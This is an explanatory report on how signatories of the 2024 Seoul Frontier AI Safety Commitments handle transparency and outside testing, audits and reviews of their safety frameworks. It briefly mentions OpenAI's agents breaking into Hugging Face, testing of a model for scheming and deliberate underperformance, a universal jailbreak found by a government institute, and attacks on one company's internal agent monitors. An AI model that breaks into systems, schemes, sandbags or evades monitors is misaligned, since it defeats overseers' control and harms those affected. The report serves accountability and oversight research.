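# How Seoul signatories kept the transparency and external-input commitment

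## What did the companies promise about transparency and outside involvement?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by developers of advanced AI about how they will manage severe risks from their most capable models. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, six months after the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (with Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian developer Magic, and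 the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, three days after the last four companies signed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

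The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a preamble and eight paragraphs under three "outcomes". Paragraphs I to V cover risk management. Companies promise to assess their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, plan safeguards, decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and keep improving these practices. Paragraph VI covers accountability inside the company. Paragraphs VII and VIII, which make up Outcome 3, cover transparency towards outsiders. All eight apply only to "frontier" AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

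### Paragraph VII: openness, with exceptions

In paragraph VII, the signatories promise public transparency on how they implement paragraphs I to VI, which cover risk assessments, thresholds, safeguards and internal oversight. A company's safety framework provides part of this by describing what the company intends to do. Implementation also includes what the company then did with a particular model. Companies usually report that in a system card (some call it a model card), which describes one model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

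Two exceptions allow a company to withhold information from the public. It may do so if releasing the information would increase risk, or if the information is commercially sensitive and disclosure would do harm "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The grammar leaves some doubt about whether this proportionality test also applies to the risk exception. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) applies it to commercial information, so a company must weigh a trade secret's sensitivity against what the public would gain from disclosure. In one of Belfield's examples, disclosing the amount of computing power used in a training run could reveal something about a company's costs to rivals, but it would also help governments and the public predict how capable the model will be.

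When companies keep detailed information from the public, they "should still share" it with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate". On security, for example, Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly that its data centre is sufficiently protected and give its government the details. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the US government. Either company may also treat the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, as a trusted actor.

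This private channel is hard to observe because Paragraph VII does not require companies to say when they have given information to a government instead of the public, or when they have used an exception at all. If a system card does not mention a test, a reader cannot tell whether the company withheld the result for good reason, passed it to officials, or never ran the test.

The signing companies had not agreed on what information to share with whom. The UK AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) invited signatories and researchers to submit papers for a conference in November 2024, three months before the Paris deadline. The topics included what companies should share with everyone, with select groups and with governments only, and what opportunities outsiders had to contribute to the frameworks.

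### Paragraph VIII: three things to explain

Paragraph VIII is about people outside the company. Signatories will explain "how, if at all," external actors take part in three different activities:

- Assessing the risks of the company's models. This is the familiar case, in which an external evaluator (a government institute, company or nonprofit outside the developer) tests a model, for instance to find out whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon.
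- Judging the adequacy of the safety framework. Here the question is whether the policy is good enough: whether the thresholds are in the right place, and whether the planned safeguards would hold.
- Checking adherence to the framework. An outsider looks at whether the company did what its own policy lays down. Such a check is a compliance review.

A company can closely follow a lax safety framework or skip half the steps in a strict one, so adherence to a framework is distinct from the framework's adequacy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) covers adherence and treats reviews of adequacy as separate work. Testing a model is different from both kinds of review. An evaluator may spend weeks probing a system for dangerous knowledge without learning whether the company held the internal meetings or applied the security controls that its framework requires.

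The paragraph lists governments, civil society, academics and the public as examples of external actors, and "such as" leaves room for others, including commercial testing firms. It sets no standard for how independent an outsider must be, so a contractor whom the developer chooses and pays would seem to count.

Accounts of paragraph VIII have tended to leave parts of it out. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report on the signing, described a promise to explain how outsiders "are involved in the risk assessment process". This omits the adequacy of a company's safety framework, the company's adherence to it, and the words "if at all". The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a guide from an industry body, quotes all three activities in a footnote, but the recommendation in the main text tied to that footnote is for a framework to indicate how outsiders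 took part in developing it, "if applicable". Developing a framework is only loosely related to judging whether the finished one is adequate, and has no bearing on whether the company adheres to it. The guide separately recommends that companies specify external oversight of implementation, "as appropriate".

The exceptions for risk and commercial secrets apply only to paragraph VII, and paragraph VIII has none of its own. This may matter less than it seems, because paragraph VIII asks companies to "explain" without setting a minimum level of detail, so a company with something to protect can keep its explanation brief.

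### Explaining and involving

Paragraph VIII commits signatories to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", but not to involve any. A signatory can therefore keep the commitment by stating that it involves no one, but breaks it if it works with outsiders on all three activities and publishes nothing about their involvement.

The two other passages on outsiders use "should", whereas "explain" in paragraph VIII falls under the firmer "They will". Under paragraph I, risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and the possible evaluators include independent third parties and home governments. This gives companies a reason to take outside results seriously when they have them, but it is no plain promise to commission any. Under paragraph II, companies should define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including home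 governments as appropriate. Of the eight paragraphs, this one comes closest to a duty to involve outsiders, but it applies only to setting thresholds and lets the companies decide whom they trust.

The preamble contains a stronger promise of outside involvement. In it, the signatories affirm that they will implement current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model. A company with no outside testers could therefore satisfy paragraph VIII by saying that it has none, but it would still fall short of the preamble.

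Outside access was already contentious when the companies signed. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to UK AISI before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not done so, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

Suppose a company writes in its framework that no outsider tests its models. It has fully met its duty to explain outside involvement in risk assessment, even though the answer is unflattering. It still has to explain whether outsiders help judge the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it, since an outside lawyer or auditor might review either. Suppose a second company writes that three independent organisations test its models before release, but does not name them. This sounds far more open, but it also covers only risk assessment, and the reader learns little even about that.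 Nobody can ask the organisations what access they had, how long they worked or whether they agree with the company's summary. The first company's claim is easier to refute, because a single outside tester could disprove it by coming forward.

The second company would also struggle to justify its silence on grounds of secrecy. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to regard the identity of their outside testers as commercially sensitive, because they publish such information in papers and system cards after training. Naming the testers would also add little or no danger to them, because there are so few that attackers could guess who they are anyway.

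A third company might write that UK AISI tested its latest model for two weeks, but that no outsider has reviewed its framework or checks its compliance. This would fully satisfy paragraph VIII, even though outsiders fill only one of the three roles.

### When a company changes its approach

The signatories expected their methods to change as the science developed. They promised in the preamble that if their approach to any of the eight paragraphs changed, they would be open about it, "including their reasons, through public updates". Under this promise, a company that starts or stops using outside evaluators should publicly explain why.

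*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of companies' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, with the companies' own accounts of what they had revised. The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. On a strict count, the accounts failed to identify 64% of them, because a reader could not learn which commitment, or class of commitments, had changed and in what direction. On a lenient count, which accepts a bare mention of the class, the share was 30%. The lenient figure is safer to rely on, since the language models that Zhu used as second coders often drew the line between a full and a partial announcement differently. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". xAI published no account for any of its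 four revisions in the sample.

A company that does not disclose a change can hardly have given reasons for it, so these results are hard to reconcile with the preamble. But the preamble lets a company give a general reason for a revision without listing the individual promises it altered, a weakness that Zhu also finds in newer law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of materially modifying a framework, and the European Union's code of practice calls for a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

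### What the text leaves out

The commitments do not prescribe a format. The Frontier Model Forum thinks the explanation under paragraph VIII belongs in the safety framework, which is sensible because the preamble has companies use the framework to show what they have done. But paragraph VIII does not specify where the explanation should appear, so a company could point to a system card or a blog post instead.

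The commitments set only one deadline, the Paris summit, and it applies to the framework. They do not tie the publication of test results to a model's release, and they set no deadline for the public reporting of capabilities and limitations promised in the preamble. British lawmakers nevertheless accused Google of failing to honour the commitments by publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

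*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, finds that the laboratories do not have to justify their safety decisions to any forum, and that they write the commitments, define the risks and pick the criteria themselves. The British government has not taken on the role of such a forum. In July 2025 it received two parliamentary questions, one on its assessment of Google's compliance and one on what it was doing to ensure that all signatories kept their commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied to both that the government expected signatories to "stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in continuing discussions with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025; Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

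Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments. The campaign group PauseAI, which says Google broke them, acknowledges that they were "not enforced in any jurisdiction". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the UK government's May 2024 press release but said regulation would have to accompany them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a House of Commons committee was still asking ministers whether voluntary commitments were enough.

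There is no official standard for judging this commitment, so the standard has to come from the wording of paragraph VIII. The first test is whether a company said anything about involving outsiders, and in which of three activities: assessing risks, judging the framework's adequacy, or checking adherence to it. The other tests are how specifically it described who took part and what they did, and whether someone outside the company can check this.

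## What do the signatories' safety frameworks say about outsiders?

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR counted these twelve in March 2025, a month after the Paris deadline, and again in December.

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the safety frameworks, six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on the user's own device, but METR counts neither company among the twelve.

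The list had not changed by early 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names the same six companies, in a version that mentions a policy Anthropic issued in February 2026. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic published new documents later that year, but each already had a framework. The figure of twelve is therefore reliable for early 2026 but less certain for the end of the year.

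### Firm promises and optional ones

Companies revise these documents often, so the version matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is voluntary, and its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers its legal duties in California and the European Union. For Meta and xAI, the table gives the 2025 wording that METR and Stelling and colleagues analysed, though both companies have since issued newer versions.

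The columns are the three activities in paragraph VIII. "Firm" means the company writes that it will do something, and "optional" means it leaves the decision to its own judgement. "None recorded" means neither the passages METR quotes on accountability nor the results of Stelling and colleagues contain a role for an outsider in that activity.

| Company and version | Assessing risks | Judging the framework | Checking adherence |
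|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Firm in one case: outside review of a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model. Otherwise it "usually" seeks outside feedback | None recorded | Firm: outside review about once a year, of procedure only |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Optional: outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them, "when available and feasible" | None recorded | None for the framework as a whole; outside audits cover security |
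| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Optional: "may engage" outsiders; experts "as needed" | The company's own yearly review | The company's own yearly review |
| Meta, 2025 | Optional: external experts "where appropriate" | None recorded | None recorded |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Conversations with external experts help it find new risks | None recorded | Internal audit (2025 wording) |
| Amazon, 2025 | None recorded | None recorded | Internal programme |
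| G42, 2025 | Optional: expert advice "as deemed appropriate" | None recorded | Firm: external audit every year |
| xAI, August 2025 | Optional: "may" give outside red teams unredacted reports | None recorded | The company's own regular review |

The middle column lists no outsiders. Google DeepMind comes closest to addressing the subject, because it promises to assess at least once a year whether its framework is appropriate and whether the company has followed it. It draws on outside research and information from industry forums, but its own staff make both assessments and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review them. This suggests that no outsider judges the framework, though the company doesn't say so.

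Only Anthropic and G42 firmly promise to have outsiders check whether they follow their frameworks. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, commits to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic will commission a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it followed its main procedures. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that a risk assessment took place without asking whether its conclusion was right.

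Anthropic has the most detailed arrangement for risk assessment of the twelve. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its models. It must obtain an outside review only when the report both covers a model that passes Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and omits so much from the public version that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board of directors, can also request a review at other times and must approve the choice of reviewers.

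Once a review starts, the terms favour the reviewers. Anthropic gives them the report within a week of giving it to its board and asks them for public comments within thirty days. It redacts only what the law requires or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. The reviewers may have no financial interest in the company. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Anthropic says no established organisations or procedures exist for this work and calls its approach an experiment.

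Anthropic also promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and aims to give a short justification for each, though Paragraph VII requires neither.

OpenAI's policy is to use outside testers only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, suitable testers are available and the work is feasible. It sets similar conditions for outside tests of its safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether a model is safe enough to release, "may opt" to hear from independent experts. In the framework it wrote for regulators, OpenAI says it uses feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and government agencies "where appropriate".

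Google DeepMind writes that it "may engage relevant external actors, including governments". This wording is a particular problem under paragraph VIII because a company could truthfully use it whether it had ten outside testers or none. A plain statement that no outsider tests the models would be more informative. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the institute GovAI, similarly criticises the company for not specifying when outside experts would come in, what they would do or what information they would get.

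The four remaining companies say little about outsiders. Cohere mentions red-teaming with outsiders and penetration testing by independent third parties, in which hired specialists try to break into its systems. Magic's engineers run its tests "potentially in collaboration with external advisers". The passages METR quotes from Naver and Nvidia describe only internal bodies and staff.

### Accountability without outsiders

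METR finds "accountability" in all twelve frameworks, which is correct under its definition because it counts internal governance as well as outside scrutiny and public disclosure. Naver meets this definition through a research centre, a working group and its own board. Amazon meets it through reports to senior executives, who also approve the safeguards, and a promise to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a model.

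The excerpts under this heading can also leave out a company's promise to involve outsiders. For G42, METR quotes a passage about a governance board of four company officers, but not the stronger commitment to an annual external audit. METR's twelve out of twelve therefore shows that every publisher has some arrangement for overseeing its policy, but not how many let an outsider take part.

### How two watchdogs graded the frameworks

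The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, put a tracker online on the day of the Paris deadline and publicised its findings nine days later. It graded the sixteen original signatories on the promises they had made in Seoul. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of their promises.

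The tracker's author called it one opinionated take on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented, so its grades are best read as opinion. The grades also cover the whole Seoul text, and vague risk thresholds are a leading complaint, so readers cannot tell from a poor grade how a company dealt with paragraph VIII.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% if a company does not mention a practice to 100% if it fully meets the criterion. Two researchers each scored part of the criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores. A company that says it "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that says it "will" take it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score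 54%.

Four of the criteria bear on openness and outsiders:

- Transparency of evaluation results. Scores ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic led, followed by OpenAI and Microsoft at 64% and Google DeepMind at 43%.
- External audit. G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%. Cohere received 25%, while Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each received 10%.
- Sharing information with governments and other companies. G42 and Anthropic scored 90%, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less, OpenAI among them with 10%.
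- Non-interference, meaning a promise to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without suppression. All twelve scored 0%.

Frameworks that promise more public disclosure do not necessarily promise more disclosure to governments. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a model, but does not specify what it would share with officials. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, but does not commit to publishing evaluation results. The disclosures section in version 3.1 of its framework still covers only governments and other organisations.

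OpenAI's promise also differs between documents. The Preparedness Framework commits the company to releasing its findings for "major deployments", while the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, commits it to publishing them "with each frontier model release". The announcement's wording sounds broader and leaves less room to argue that a particular release was too small to count.

One of the zeros for non-interference, Anthropic's, is now out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Anthropic now gives reviewers of its Risk Reports the freedom to publish, which would earn some credit, although this does not extend to every outside organisation that tests a model.

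G42's high marks also call for some caution. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues also point out that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

None of these scores measures compliance with the Seoul commitments. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their risk management, and the study presents them as an aspiration. A company that scores 0% for external audit can still comply with paragraph VIII by stating that no outsiders audit it. A score of 90% shows that a company has promised an audit but not whether it has held one, because the study scores only documents. Even if the audit took place, it might be of little use, because the method cannot detect an auditor who lacks expertise or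 independence.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that the newer, fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes still lacked "genuinely independent audits".

### What changed, and whether companies explained it

Much of the recent rewriting of these frameworks responds to law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. One provision, which METR quotes, comes close to the first part of paragraph VIII. It requires a large developer deploying a new frontier model to publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing the catastrophic risks. A general statement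 that the developer may consult experts does not meet this requirement.

Companies have fitted the new duties into their existing policies in different ways. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* separates the company's compliance framework from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company continues as a voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) likewise calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and treats the new document as an application of it. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with the Californian law. A reader looking for a company's answer to paragraph VIII may therefore have to read two documents that define the risks they cover differently.

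xAI's 2025 revision of its framework is the clearest failure to keep the promise to explain changes. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), published in February, committed the company to having external red teams test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August. It says only that the company "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, which allows much weaker scrutiny than testing the safeguards. xAI also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats with a statement that it "may" do so.

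In xAI's defence, the February text was a draft, and it applied to future models that the company had not begun to develop. Stelling and colleagues add that a weaker public text need not mean weaker practice inside the company. But dropping a planned outside test is a change of approach, and Zhu found no published account of it or of xAI's other revisions. A casual reader could easily have missed the change, because the February draft listed "third-party review" among its subjects and the same phrase appears near the beginning of both the August version and the December version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025).

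Google DeepMind did better with version 3.0 of its safety framework in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced it in a blog post that described new risk domains and a refined assessment process, and presented the update as a response to emerging risks. That meets the promise in general terms, though Zhu's example of the deleted "2x" shows how much a company's announcement can leave out.

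Version 3.1 came with less explanation. According to the GovAI researcher, it was the first version without a press release. Google DeepMind highlighted six changes at the end of the document but gave a purpose for only one, a higher security standard meant to protect against insiders and attackers who do not work for a state. The public mostly has to guess why the company made the others.

Anthropic made the most controversial revision and explained it at the greatest length. Version 3.0 of its framework, from February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause development on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused company could no longer do safety research. It now separates what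 it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues contrast this "extensive public reasoning" with the unexplained changes elsewhere.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or removed earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

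Critics of Anthropic's change objected to it as a breach of trust as well as on its merits. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that employees had described the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The charge is serious, but the Seoul text allows companies to change course if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did.

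Its record on the passages about outsiders is more mixed. Under version 2.2, the company would seek input from external experts while developing and carrying out its capability and safeguard assessments. Under version 3.4, it will "usually" seek feedback from trusted external parties on a Risk Report. Its governance measures no longer include a promise to notify the US government when a model needs stronger protection. But the company has added outside reviews, which the reviewers are free to publish about, and has kept the yearly compliance review.

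Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the versions of its safety framework. It also publishes marked-up copies showing the changes for four of the eight versions listed in May 2026, but not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. The company explains its changes less consistently. For version 3.1, it explained that readers had found two passages unclear. The log records that version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers over external review, but includes no reason for them.

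## What did signatories disclose about outside testing and review in practice?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the broadest comparison of what companies disclose about their outside testers. The index covers nine companies, seven of which signed the commitments: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai). Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence the Institute had gathered by 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey. Among the signatories, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey.

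For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, xAI and Z.ai a D, and Mistral a D-. The ten indicators behind these grades cover things such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and how it lobbies on safety laws, but not outside testing. Outside testing counts towards the risk assessment grade, for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and Z.ai and Mistral an F.

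One of the ten indicators is named after the Seoul commitments, but it only tracks whether a company has published a safety framework and put it into practice. A company could therefore earn the best entry without explaining anything under paragraph VIII. The index lists Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks are in operation. Anthropic's entry is based on its own answer to the survey. The index lists implementation as in progress for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and lists no published framework for Z.ai and Mistral.

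### Who tested the models

The index contains more information on paragraph VIII in its notes on each company's flagship model. In the table, "helpful-only" means a version of the model without the training to refuse harmful requests, which lets testers see what it is capable of. US CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to UK AISI.

| Company and model | Outside testers named | Access | Payment | Control of publication |
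|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US CAISI, UK AISI | Two to three weeks at most; helpful-only or base model | Offered to all, never dependent on results; some decline | OpenAI must approve results from before release and has the final say on its system card |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks at most; safety filters off | Paid, not dependent on conclusions | Google DeepMind writes the summaries and has the final say |
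| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Versions from before release; full view of the model's written reasoning in alignment tests | Not specified | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | Helpful-only or base model | Not specified | Not specified |
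| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified | – | – | – |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None commissioned, according to its survey answer | – | – | – |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | – | – | – |

OpenAI gave the fullest account. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and for deliberate underperformance in tests. SecureBio and US CAISI tested its biological capabilities, and Irregular, US CAISI and UK AISI tested its hacking capabilities. OpenAI also stated that US CAISI, UK AISI and METR had no financial ties to it, although METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly. The company had already described its general approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), which the index cites for the payment terms.

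External testers who work on an OpenAI model before its release are bound by a confidentiality agreement and need OpenAI's approval to publish that work. After release, the same organisations can test the public version and publish without approval. Some findings never become public, and OpenAI says some evaluators prefer this, including US CAISI and UK AISI for some of their work.

OpenAI also disclosed that the outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad use inside the company. The tests could still inform the decision to release the model, but they came too late to protect against anything it might have done internally. Meta completed its outside tests before broad internal use. The index's main text lists only OpenAI as disclosing how outside tests related to internal use, although Meta's answer appears in the same document.

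Meta named the most organisations, eight, and described what each one worked on. Readers who doubt its account could contact them, but Meta did not say whether they are free to answer. Google DeepMind named three testers, which is far more useful than its framework's promise that it "may engage" outsiders, and it vets them for independence. However, readers have only the company's own high-level summaries of what the testers found.

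Anthropic disclosed less about outside testing than OpenAI did, although it has the best grade for information sharing. It named only UK AISI and gave no information about the length of the tests or financial ties.

xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 specified no outside tester, which could mean that there were none or that the company did not report them. Z.ai removed that doubt by telling the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. This is a literal answer to paragraph VIII's question about risk assessment, and a better one than Mistral's silence. But Z.ai gave it in someone else's questionnaire, and the answer does not cover the other two activities, judging a framework and checking adherence to it.

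A company may also name a tester that could not confirm the model was safe. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around its safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed this. But UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public must rely on OpenAI's statement that the fix worked.

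These findings cover seven companies up to early June 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out later that month, too late to be included in the index. The index also leaves out thirteen signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, Naver, Cohere, Nvidia and G42, so it doesn't show whether those companies name their testers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies told it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

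### Outside reviews of a company's own conclusions

Besides testing a model directly, an outsider can review the developer's own tests and judge whether they support the developer's conclusions. The Future of Life Institute looked for such reviews and entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine flagship models.

That entry is too negative about Anthropic as a company. METR had published two relevant reviews in the three months before the index's cut-off date. Both concerned Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the model in the index, which is probably why they did not count. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", which is hard to reconcile with METR's work.

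Such reviews go back at least to October 2025, when METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. That month, METR also published a summary of its review of OpenAI's methodology for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published separate reviews of the February and March texts, with an appendix explaining how the reviews differ. In May, METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI automating research. Readers can see how the outside reviewer's opinion changed as Anthropic's argument changed, which they cannot do from the excerpt usually included in a system card.

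The most informative case is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but the published version includes this disagreement.

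A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Several companies shared models and information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR plans to repeat this assessment periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

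These reviews assess whether a company's conclusions about danger are sound, so they mostly belong under risk assessment in paragraph VIII. The November review comes closest to addressing adherence because it concerns whether models had reached a warning threshold, but it does not check whether staff followed Anthropic's procedures. None of the reviews makes a general judgement on whether Anthropic's framework is strict enough.

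METR's reviews cannot replace the compliance reviews that Anthropic and G42 promise. Anthropic's yearly check is meant to cover procedure, not substantive conclusions, which is roughly the reverse of what METR has done. It is unclear whether that check or G42's annual audit has taken place. Either company could clarify this by naming the reviewer, the period covered and the result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

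In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their offices. The argument for this is that testing the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face, where the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot examine through access to the model alone. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to do such work, but the sequence of events at OpenAI supports the argument.

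Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge in September. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess models during training. Companies have disclosed less about checking adherence than about any other part of paragraph VIII.

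In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. The other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

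Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These are the two exceptions in paragraph VII. Anthropic's solution is to show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

An assessment published three weeks later showed how much evidence such terms can keep from readers. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and it could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

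Paragraph VII may well permit this, since faster progress by competitors could count as a commercial harm and perhaps as a risk. METR was able to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is more than paragraph VII requires. But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning without the missing evidence, so they have to trust METR.

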